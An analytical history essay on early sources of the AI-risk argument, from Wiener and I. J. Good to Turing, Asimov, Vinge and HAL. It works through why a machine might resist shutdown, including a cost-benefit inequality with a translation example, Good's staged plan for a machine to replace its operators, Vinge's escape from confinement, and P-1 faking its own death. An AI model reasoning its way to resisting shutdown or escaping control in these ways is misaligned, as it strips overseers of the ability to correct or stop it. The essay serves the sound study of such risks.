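The "subsidiary intentions" in Samuel's reply would now be called instrumental goals, which are the basis of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. Samuel assumed that the programmer's rules would keep such intentions harmless, and in checkers they do, because the program considers only legal moves. Wiener came close to the same idea when he wrote that designers may not understand the "real tactical intentions" of a machine's operations. Neither man asked which such intentions a capable machine would be likely to form.

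Samuel's point about instructions doesn't weaken the argument from speed either, because a machine can follow instructions faster than anyone can reconsider them. By 1981 Samuel himself said that computers were a million times faster than the brain. He still described Wiener's later concern with automation as an almost paranoid obsession, and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He admitted to Masani that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much.

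Twenty years of useful computers are fair evidence against anyone who expected an early catastrophe. They are weaker evidence against a warning about handing irreversible decisions to learning machines, because people had seldom done that by 1981.

### Resources and resistance in Wiener's texts

*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, notes the strong overlap between Wiener's article and later discussions of AI risk, and quotes the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice. Pinker reads the passage about the learning genie as a warning about value alignment, the problem of getting a machine's goals to match those of its makers. Both readers recognise part 1 of the later argument, that a machine pursues its goal as given. Wiener states this part fully and gives the reason for it.

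Part 2, that intelligence does not correct the goal, appears in Wiener's work in a limited form. A learning machine changes its methods according to a criterion of success, so more learning brings it closer to meeting that criterion, however foolish it is. Bostrom expects the machine to protect its goal, whereas Wiener thought the goal could change unless engineers fixed it. He wrote in the 1954 edition that if engineers do not build the rules of legal chess into a learning machine as fixed constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something quite different.

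In 1960 Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to the levels of strategy at which machines might operate. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, though that level would keep rising. His warning applies whether or not machines eventually surpass the brain, because a machine can act too fast for people to stop it without being more intelligent than they are.

Part 4 requires a machine that takes resources as a means to its goal. One of Wiener's machines, Samuel's checkers program, does this, but only within the game. It values pieces and mobility because they help it win. In *God and Golem* Wiener explains that a player who keeps his mobility and freedom of choice is usually better off, which is close to what Bostrom says about resources in general. But the program cannot value anything outside the game, and Wiener never suggests that a better one might try to acquire a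 second computer. The bottle factory uses up glass and money, but these belong to its owner, and Wiener does not imagine it obtaining more. The broom fetches water because that is its task. Wiener also discusses self-copying machines at length in *God and Golem*, but as a parallel to biological reproduction. He does not suggest that a machine would make copies to reach a goal.

In Goethe's poem, the apprentice splits the broom with an axe, and both halves get up and carry water. Wiener leaves this out of both his retellings. The incident might have led him towards part 5, the claim that a machine resists interference as a means to its goal, though the halves only continue the broom's work and nothing in the poem suggests that they try to protect themselves.

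Wiener comes closest to part 5 in his unpublished 1949 essay. In the excerpts that Markoff selected, he writes that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". He adds that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, and that people have no reason to expect such beings to be well disposed towards them. This is resistance of a sort, but Wiener attributes it to independence, with a hint of ill will. He does not say that a machine would resist confinement because confinement would keep it from finishing its task. Other authors came closer to describing machines that actively prevent their own shutdown. In Wiener's worked examples, people lose control because the machine follows instructions literally and they react too slowly, but they could still switch it off if they knew in time that they should.

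Wiener did make one very general claim, which a reader could mistake for part 6, the claim that almost any goal would lead a machine to acquire resources and resist control. He wrote in 1960 that disaster is to be expected wherever two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose and communicate it incompletely. This covers brooms, talismans, factories and war machines, whatever their goals. But the claim is about bad instructions, and it gives no reason to think that a bottle factory and a war machine would pursue the same things.

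## Good: a machine that designs better machines

Good asked what would happen once people had built a machine cleverer than everybody, whereas Wiener's warning did not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. Good's answer supplies part 3 of the later argument, that machines grow too capable for people to count on outthinking them. He also coined the term "intelligence explosion". Between 1958 and 1998 he also wrote about machines with aims, a selfish one and a docile one, though most of these remarks are only a sentence or two long. By the end of that period he had reversed his view of how the development of such machines would turn out.

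### Codebreaking, chess and the perceptron

Irving John Good, known as Jack, was a Cambridge mathematician with a passion for chess. A year into the Second World War, the British chess champion Hugh Alexander recruited him to Bletchley Park, where codebreakers worked on German messages. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary film-maker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes Good as Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. Turing had worked out the basic principles of computation in the 1930s. Good was also one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. He and Turing played chess, which Good won, and talked about intelligent machines.

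Turing later expected such machines to take control. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him in 1951 predicting that machines, once they began to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". It also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in 1949 that automata below a critical size could build only simpler automata. He thought that automata above that size could each build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Good used the words "explosion" and "critical size" ten years later. He may have taken them from von Neumann, but shared words are weak evidence of influence, and Good's footnotes trace the idea to a remark he published in 1951.

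Good described the intelligence explosion in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Barrat dates the idea a few years too late, to talks Good gave in 1962, and says IBM had asked Good to assess the perceptron two years before those talks. The perceptron was a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine form concepts, such as "square" and "circle", without precise programming. Most of the lecture is about nerve cells and the perceptron, which did not greatly impress Good; he listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions. He discussed the consequences of success only on the last page.

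### The argument of 1965

The version usually quoted is in Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces Good's note on how he wrote it. He gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. He therefore wrote the paper at nearly the same time as an essay he published in 1962, so differences between the two probably don't mean he changed his mind.

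Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes him three sentences. With its missing step put in, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
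4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on for many steps.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but it establishes only that the machine is a better designer than people are. For an explosion, it has to design something better than itself. People built the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on their work. This is reasonable if they understood what they were building, but Good suspected that they wouldn't. He thought an efficient machine would contain partly random networks, and he recommended randomness because it may solve some problems of design "by simply evading them". Engineers who have evaded a problem have no solution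 to pass on, so their machine would have to discover why it works before it could design a better one.

Good leaves step 4 unstated. His paragraph moves directly from what one machine could design to an explosion, which follows only if each improvement makes the next one feasible and the gains don't shrink too quickly. When the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument in *The Singularity*, he includes the missing premise that each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn.

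### Whether the gains grow or run out

An invented scale shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 and its first redesign adds 10 points. After that, each gain is *r* times the one before, so that

score after *n* redesigns = 100 + 10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

| Redesigns | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 134 | 150 | 174 |
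| 10 | 145 | 200 | 360 |
| 20 | 149 | 300 | 1,967 |
| 30 | just under 150 | 400 | 11,919 |

If each gain is 1.2 times the last, the score after thirty redesigns is more than a hundred times its starting value. But if each gain is only 0.8 times the last, the score never reaches 150, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Chalmers's wording requires. The premise therefore has to cover the size of the gains as well as their existence.

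The table counts redesigns but not the time they take. Suppose *r* is 1.2 but the work gets harder, so that the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before. Ten redesigns then take 113 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. If *r* is only 1 but the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them can be completed within two years.

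Good expected large gains mostly for reasons of cost and size. He was answering B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. As Barrat quotes him, Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought one could probably have an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the money. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his 1962 essay, gives a similar sequence, in which the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then match a human baby at many times the expense, and get "the baby Newton and better" for a further small percentage. Good expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons.

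These are reasons to think that people could get from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one cheaply. We can't infer much about *r* from them, because the second doubling of the budget might produce a smaller improvement than the first.

In a footnote to the 1962 essay, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insoluble problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", as firms and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, and why genius is linked to madness. Good preferred other explanations, that a larger head would make people top-heavy and that geniuses and madmen have often had a bad time as children. Neither skull size nor an unhappy childhood would limit a machine, and he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling.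 This was a guess with a few arguments behind it, and he presented it as one. In case he was wrong, he suggested that specially bred human geniuses might carry science forward instead, and perhaps find a way past the machines' ceiling. An editor of the volume added that some problems might defeat even a very good machine for a long time, and gave psychical research as the example.

The intelligence explosion matters less to the danger than its fame suggests. By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine would already far surpass everyone, so people could not count on outthinking it even if progress stopped there. An explosion would also leave them no time to get used to it.

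In 1958, Good worried that people would have too little time to adapt to intelligent machines. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be useless until it came near a critical size, so only a very short period would separate having no good machine from having many excellent ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because gradual progress would lengthen the transition and give people "a chance to adapt". Like Wiener, Good feared that people would understand too late, although his society might have a few years to respond, while Wiener's operator has only minutes to find the switch.

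Good's predicted dates were wrong. In the IBM lecture he predicted a really useful artificial brain in 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. The 1965 paper concludes that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the end of the century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The missed dates are not evidence about *r*, because nobody had reached the point where the series starts.

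### An aim that somebody has to supply

In the IBM lecture, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to be put to work designing a better one. After the explosion that followed, machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter. Good gave his remedy in one sentence, saying that the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

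The remark assumes that a machine could be intelligent enough to set off the explosion and still lack the aim of serving people, because nobody would have to give machines this aim if intelligent machines were automatically kind. This assumption is at least part of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

Good makes the separation clearer earlier in the same lecture, where he defines learning for any "organization" that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it. The organisation learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. It may also have a method for making such changes, and Good calls improving that method learning of type II. The series can continue to higher types.

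Samuel's checkers program learns in this sense when it adjusts its weights. If it found a better rule for adjusting them, that would be learning of type II. It could continue through any number of types without evaluating whether winning at checkers is a worthwhile goal, because at every level, improvement means getting better at winning.

Good's definition of learning is very close to part 2 of the later argument, that intelligence does not correct the goal, and is more general than Wiener's version. But a definition can't stop a machine from dropping its aim for another. Such a machine would not be learning in Good's sense, but Good gave no reason why a clever machine wouldn't do this. Bostrom gives one in his argument for goal-content integrity.

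Good also did not say how the extermination would come about. The machines might hate people, somebody might give them a wicked aim, or they might pursue a harmless aim in a way that left people no room to live. Only the last is the later argument. Readers who know Bostrom will automatically assume Good meant it, but the lecture supports it no better than the other two.

In the 1962 essay he wrote that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if they were properly "motivated" (the quotation marks are his). To the objection that a machine can't be motivated because it feels neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain after all. Wiener had attributed purpose to a torpedo in the same sense. The missile also illustrates that a motive can come from a machine's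 maker and have nothing to do with the machine's intelligence.

### The selfish machine

The 1962 essay is cheerful. In it, once people have their baby Newton, they educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science then advances faster than ever before. The machines eliminate disease, which leads to overpopulation, and design efficient robots, which leads to unemployment. Good expected the machines to propose remedies for both, and thought people would accept sensible advice if it came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

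Good then raised the difficulty that if "a machine were selfish it might not wish to replace itself" with a much better machine of its own design. He proposed getting round this by "permitting the machine to improve itself, for example, by becoming larger", then changed the subject to the United Nations.

In these two sentences, Good presents self-preservation as a trait that some machines may have. His machine is reluctant because it is selfish, and the word "if" leaves open whether any real machine would be selfish. I don't think this is an early statement of self-preservation as an instrumental goal, though it is easy to read it that way. In the later argument, a machine protects itself so that it can carry out its task, whereas Good's machine has no task that its replacement would interrupt.

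The two explanations predict different behaviour. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems would not object to a successor that proves them faster, since more theorems would get proved. It would object to a successor that composed music. A selfish machine would object to both, because either would replace it. Good's difficulty is the selfish kind, since his machine refuses a successor simply because the successor is much better.

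Good's remedy suits that kind of machine because it lets the machine stay and become cleverer. Good treated this growth as a harmless concession, but it looks less safe in light of Omohundro's argument that extra hardware is one of the first things a machine would want for nearly any goal. Good worried that selfishness might delay the intelligence explosion. He did not suggest that a selfish machine would do anything to the people who wanted to replace it, only that it would decline to design its replacement.

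Just before this, Good had remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or many. He did not connect this to the selfish machine, but it raises a problem for that machine, which would have to determine whether a successor wired directly to it was a replacement or an extension.

Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, since separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!" he joked. But nobody orders this merger, and Good does not explain why the machines would want it. He also does not ask how the United Nations would control a machine that had just ended the Cold War without being told to.

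### Improvement on request

Apart from that summit, people start nearly all the improvement in Good's early texts. In 1958 he had them put the machine to work on a better design, and in 1962 he had them "ask it" for one. In 1965 he wrote only that the machine "could" design better machines and that an explosion would then unquestionably follow. The argument also needs a reason for the machine to design them, and in the two earlier texts the reason is that its owners want it to. That is enough, since owners are unlikely to leave such a capable machine idle.

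Two passages give the machine a larger part in its own improvement. In the IBM lecture, Good suggested that an automaton able to detect when it had found a better way of classifying its experience could "reward" itself by strengthening the procedures that had led there. It could then sometimes improve without any outward response, much as a child enjoys understanding things for its own sake, which Good remembered doing at the age of three. But the designers would have built in the reward, and the automaton would improve because the reward favours improvement. The other passage, about the selfish machine, mentions permitting growth, which makes sense only if the machine might want to grow, and there the desire comes from selfishness. Neither passage describes a machine with some unrelated goal working out that it would reach that goal sooner if it were cleverer.

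Later summaries have blurred the difference between a machine that designs other machines and one that improves itself. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, write that Good in 1965 proposed machines smart enough "to make themselves smarter", which would then spot further opportunities for improvement. His famous paragraph is about a machine that designs other machines. Good's growing machine of 1962 gives the paraphrase some support, but the paraphrase makes him sound more like Omohundro than he was. The difference matters in practice because people can look at each new model and decide whether to ask for another if the machine designs its successors on request, but their decision may have little effect if the machine has its own reasons for wanting the next model.

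### From survival to extinction

The 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." A little later, Good says that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the paper almost always leave out the opening sentence and the proviso. organism.earth's collection, for example, ends the sentence about the last invention at "ever make". Good is partly to blame, since he left out the proviso when he repeated the claim in his conclusion.

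Barrat thinks Good had in mind the arms race and other problems too complicated for unaided human thought. He connects this with Bletchley Park, where machines had helped to save Britain, though he admits the connection is indirect. It fits the paper, in which Good says that the machines will create social problems but might also solve them, along with those created by "microbes and men".

The proviso is odd because it expects people to learn how to control the machine by asking the machine. If it is docile, they can probably trust the answer, but then they already have much of the control they were asking about. If it isn't, the answer may be worthless, and they can't check it because the machine far surpasses them at this intellectual activity too.

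The most sensible reading is that the machine is docile at first but may not stay that way. A machine that is obedient today could explain how to keep it and its more capable successors obedient. That advice would be useful, but it would not explain why the first machine was docile. Good did not say in this passage how to make a machine docile or what would make it stop being docile. The clause shows that he did not take control for granted, but it gives no reason why a machine would resist control, so it does not contain part 5.

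The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. His criticism is fair to the 1965 passage but a little hard on Good in general, since Good had spoken of the extermination of the human race in 1958. Vinge's comparison also relies only on a difference in intelligence and does not mention goals, so it doesn't tell us what such a machine would do to people.

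By 1970 Good doubted that people could rely on cutting off the machine's power. Others were growing less sure of his opening sentence. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who repeated the sentence in 1974 but changed "depends" to "may depend" and added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant.

In a 1982 paper on ethical machines, Good returned to the question of what instructions to give them. "Serving human beings," the phrase from his IBM lecture, is too vague unless someone specifies which human beings and what counts as serving them. He wrote that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems. He wondered whether people had to solve them before designing an adequate ethical machine, and thought that one could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers.

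This approach has the same weakness as the 1965 proviso, with more at stake. While the machine is working on ethics, it has no adequate ethics to guide it, yet people depend on it to behave well. If aims are separate from intelligence, as the IBM lecture implies, the machine might also find the right answer and report it accurately without acting on it, so somebody would still have to make the answer its aim. Good said only that the approach "cannot be ruled out", so it would be unfair to treat it as his plan.

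Good's last known statement on the subject was private. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote playfully in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and close friend, later gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat prints, Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which he wrote during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought that international competition made them unable to prevent the machines from taking over.

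Barrat is the only source for the document, though he quotes it directly and Pendleton remembered the change of mind before she found the paper. Good's reason is that competing countries will keep asking for the next machine even if each would rather stop. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to end such rivalry by joining together, and had hoped for "an effective deus ex machina", the god who descends at the end of a play and puts everything right. In 1998 he wrote that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", but did not explain the remark. If he meant that the machine would take over because it shared its makers' love of power, his fear differed from Omohundro's, whose chess robot needs no human failings to become dangerous.

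## Early reasons why a machine might prevent its own shutdown

A machine might try to prevent its own shutdown because its designers told it to protect itself, because it has an urge to survive, as animals do, or because it has some other goal, such as winning chess games, that it cannot achieve while it is off. Only the last reason is part of the later argument, because it applies even to a machine that nobody designed to value its own existence.

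The difference becomes visible when the machine has finished its work. A machine with a rule of self-protection or an urge to survive will go on resisting. A machine that resisted only for the sake of its work has no reason left to do so. (Omohundro's chess robot never reaches this point, since there is always another game to win.)

The early texts usually describe how a machine would resist in more detail than why.

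### Self-protection as a rule

Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer, set out three laws for his robots in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law makes it obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law begins "A robot must protect its own existence", but the other two take priority. A robot should therefore obey an order to switch itself off.

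In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. Speedy was expensive, so his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law, and the men gave their order casually. When Speedy gets close to the danger near the selenium pool, the Third Law drives him back, and when he is further off, the order draws him in again, so he runs in circles round the pool. One of the men finally puts himself in danger, and the First Law forces Speedy to rescue him.

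Speedy's self-protection competes with his task, whereas in the later argument the task itself gives a machine reason to protect itself. A robot with Speedy's order and no Third Law would still try to avoid destruction on the way to the pool, because it couldn't fetch the selenium if it were destroyed. Asimov does give Speedy a motive for self-protection, but it is one that the robot's designers built in and could remove.

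### Machines as a new form of life

Samuel Butler, the obvious source for the idea that machines might evolve an urge to survive, gives it less support than one would expect. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler traces the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace an animal's ancestry, and suggests that watches may one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection among machines.

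Selection of this kind would not obviously produce an urge to survive. An animal that runs from danger tends to leave more offspring, but a steam engine that resisted its owner would be scrapped. Butler gave his future machines no such urge and expected them to rule the world in perpetual calm, with "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants".

In Butler's account, people protect the machines. Human "slaves" feed them, and physicians repair them. The machines treat people kindly because they need people for repairs and reproduction. Butler thought this dependence might end if machines developed reproductive organs of their own, but he considered this very remote.

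Butler ends his letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. If people answer that this is impossible, he says, they prove that they are already slaves. Shutdown fails in the letter because the owners won't go through with it, so the machines don't have to do anything. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a similar argument about governments, made in 1966 by a writer named Cade. A nation that restricted its machine's information would get worse decisions from it, and a nation that did not would in effect hand over control. Cade expected the major nations to have to choose between surrendering control to machines and submitting to countries that had already done so.

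Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the narrator translates a treatise against machines. Its imaginary author observes that people keep improvements that protect machines from accidents, such as the buffers on railway carriages. Selection here produces self-protection, but only as a feature of the design, since the carriage doesn't want anything. The author also expects people to accept their subjection so gradually that their desires never clash openly with those of the machines.

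### When shutdown would defeat the goal

The later argument can do without Asimov's rule and Butler's evolution, because it treats resistance as a matter of costs and benefits. Suppose that people have decided to switch a machine off, and that the machine can either let them or try to stop them. Let

- *a* be the chance that the machine's goal comes about if it stays on,
- *b* be the chance that the goal comes about anyway if it is off,
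- *q* be the chance that an attempt to stay on succeeds, and
- *c* be the cost of the attempt.

Resisting pays when

*q* × (*a* − *b*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is the gain in the chance of reaching the goal. The cost is how much the attempt itself lowers that chance, for instance by taking time away from the work or making the owners angry enough to cancel it.

Suppose a machine's goal is to get an encyclopedia translated by the end of the year. If it stays on, the chance of meeting the deadline is 90%. If its owners switch it off, a team of human translators has a 20% chance. If the machine tries to stay on and fails, the owners cancel the project and the chance falls to zero. The expected loss from trying is then (1 − *q*) × *b*, where *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds and *b* is the reduction in the chance of meeting the deadline if it fails, here 20 percentage points.

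| Situation | *q* | Gain | Cost | Chance of a translation if it resists | Chance if it allows shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak machine, human translators | 10% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 9% | 20% |
| Strong machine, human translators | 50% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 45% | 20% |
| Strong machine, good replacement ready | 50% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 45% | 88% |

The weak machine lets people switch it off only because it would probably fail if it resisted. Once its chance of success rises above about 22%, resisting serves its goal better than complying, even though the goal has not changed. The good behavior of a weak machine is therefore poor evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

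A machine has less reason to resist shutdown when a capable replacement is available. If another machine with an 88% chance of finishing the translation is ready to take over, the first should give way unless it is about 98% sure that its resistance would succeed. Good's selfish machine of 1962 would object to being replaced however well the replacement translated. Once the translation is finished, *a* and *b* are equal, so resisting gains nothing and even the smallest drawback is reason enough not to resist.

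The calculation does not involve fear, pride or dislike of people. Harm to people counts only if it makes the translation less likely or the makers included it in the goal. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College, complains that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligent machine should have values hostile to humans. He thinks it at least as plausible that the machine would admire humanity as its creator, much as religious people have worshipped theirs.

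Wilks is right that resistance is not inevitable, since a machine that admired people would count harm to them as a reason not to resist. But the translating machine resists without being hostile to anyone, because it cares only about the encyclopedia. Its makers would have to make it care about people too, or find some reason to think it would come to care about them.

### Turing on turning off the power

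Alan Turing discussed turning machines off and machines taking control in two separate talks in 1951. In *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he raised the possibility that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

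In the first talk, the machines do not resist being switched off. Turing says that even if switching them off worked, people would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He compares this to the humiliation of being overtaken by pigs or rats. He thinks the danger from machines is closer than the danger from those animals, and that if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

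Wilks leaves out the part about pigs and rats when quoting the passage, so Turing's "new danger" comes straight after the sentence about the power supply. Readers of this shortened version can easily take the danger to be a machine that people cannot switch off. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reproduces the full text, in which Turing worries that something cleverer will supersede people.

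In the second talk, Turing expects machines to take control because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. These advantages help to explain how machines could take control, but not why they would try to. Fear of death would be an odd motive to read into the talk, since Turing rules out the machines dying.

Turing may also have been teasing his listeners. Gonçalves reads his statements about the future as satire aimed at intellectuals who might sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. Turing assured those who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do, trying to understand what the machines were saying. Gonçalves argues that Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible and hoped they would help distribute power more widely. If the satirical reading is right, the remark about control was partly a taunt, and we should be careful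 about treating it as a forecast of how a machine would respond to an attempt to shut it down.

### Good's plan for keeping the power on

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) gives the most detailed early account of a machine defeating the off switch. Good proposes an association to study the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and hopes that people will have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

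Some people had suggested standing ready to cut off the machine's power if it tried to take over. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good answers that the machine could get round them in stages.

1. It recommends who should operate it, and advises paying them well.
2. It selects older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces these men with robots, to "make sure that it is not switched off".
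4. It arranges for people to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, to imprison or execute them.

At first, Good's machine only gives advice. The owners still make the appointments and pay the salaries, and no single recommendation has to look alarming. Wiener's machines escape control by acting too fast for their operators, but Good's machine could take years to carry out its plan. The detail about older men is clever, because a man close to retirement has little reason to object when a robot replaces him.

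Good found a low-risk way for a machine to raise *q* in the inequality. A machine that suggests a staffing change loses almost nothing if its owners reject the idea, and it can make another suggestion next month, whereas a machine that openly fights its operators risks everything on one attempt.

Good explains the motive in much less detail. He says the machine replaces its operators to avoid being switched off, but he does not say why it wants to stay on. The same plan would suit a machine that had a task to finish, feared death or enjoyed power.

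Good concludes that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. The comparison leaves open whether a machine would resist shutdown to achieve another goal or for its own sake, since a politician may cling to office to carry out a policy or because he likes being in office. But it shows that Good thought people shouldn't look to the off switch for safety. If a machine is clever enough to choose its own operators, people need to know what it is trying to do before they rely on being able to stop it.

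Good apparently did not think a machine would have to be conscious to take over. In the same article he imagines that machines have displaced people, who eventually die out. If the machines were not conscious, their society would continue in complex and interesting ways, but as a "zombie world" with nobody to be interested in it. Good gave such a world a value of zero, which he considered better than a society in which most people live in misery. Since he apparently did not think consciousness was necessary, conscious fear is an unlikely explanation for the machine's resistance, though he never offers another.

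### Vinge's locked house

By 1993 some people hoped to confine a superintelligent machine by limiting its contact with the outside world. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued that people could safely examine and use the results of a machine confined this way. Vinge (1993) replied in *Technological Singularity* that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner is a little over two and a half minutes for the masters. Vinge thought that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but even two weeks would give it more than 38,000 years to think.

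The argument is stronger for planning an escape than for carrying it out, because a prisoner that needs its masters to open a door has to wait while they read its message, discuss it and walk to the door. Vinge's earlier wording, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, describes the plan as "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Good's machine escapes in a very similar way, by giving its owners advice that they choose to follow.

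Vinge doesn't explain why the machine would want to get out. He relies on his readers' own wish for freedom, and they won't notice the gap because they are imagining themselves captive in the house. A machine that translated encyclopedias would have a reason to leave only if it could translate better outside, perhaps by finding more dictionaries or faster computers there, which is the kind of reason the later argument gives.

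He also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would then lead people to prefer the more dangerous machines. Like Cade's argument about governments, this explains why people might fail to control machines but does not address the machines' goals.

### HAL and P-1

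The clearest statement of the goal-based reason in these texts comes from HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault in a piece of equipment, but the crew can't find anything wrong with the part. Two astronauts shut themselves in a small pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. HAL kills one of them, along with three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the other, Dave Bowman, back into the ship.

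HAL tells Bowman that it knew about the plan to disconnect it, and adds, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." The computer has a goal, expects a shutdown to endanger that goal, and acts to prevent the shutdown. Wilks reads the film the same way, saying that HAL decided to destroy the crew by calculating consequences, and that it had a fixed final goal the humans on board knew nothing about.

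But HAL also seems to be frightened. When Bowman gets back in and starts to remove its memory, HAL tells him several times that it is afraid and can feel its mind going. By then it may have no chance of saving the mission, so its pleas look more like those of a dying person than like a calculation. Clarke's novel of the same year also suggests fear, explaining that HAL had never slept and thought disconnection meant death.

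HAL therefore has both a goal and an urge to survive, and the film doesn't separate them. According to the later argument, concern for the mission would be enough to make HAL resist shutdown, but a viewer could conclude that HAL would have been safe if its designers had made it less like a person. No one in the film suggests that a computer with a humbler job, such as keeping the ship's accounts, would have had the same reason to resist.

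According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the program P-1 in Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) finds ways to improve its own intelligence, fakes its own death, and builds up its power in secret before turning on people. Faking death is a good strategy for a machine that is still too weak to win. In the translation example, resisting at a 10% chance of success would be a mistake, but a machine that convinced everyone it was already off might wait until its chance had risen to 50%.

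Muehlhauser calls P-1's behavior "convergent instrumental goals", which is accurate only if P-1 protects itself in order to achieve some other goal. If its programmer made survival and growth its purpose from the start, then P-1 is like Asimov's robots, whose makers programmed them to protect themselves. The events Muehlhauser lists would look the same in either case.

### Tests on language models

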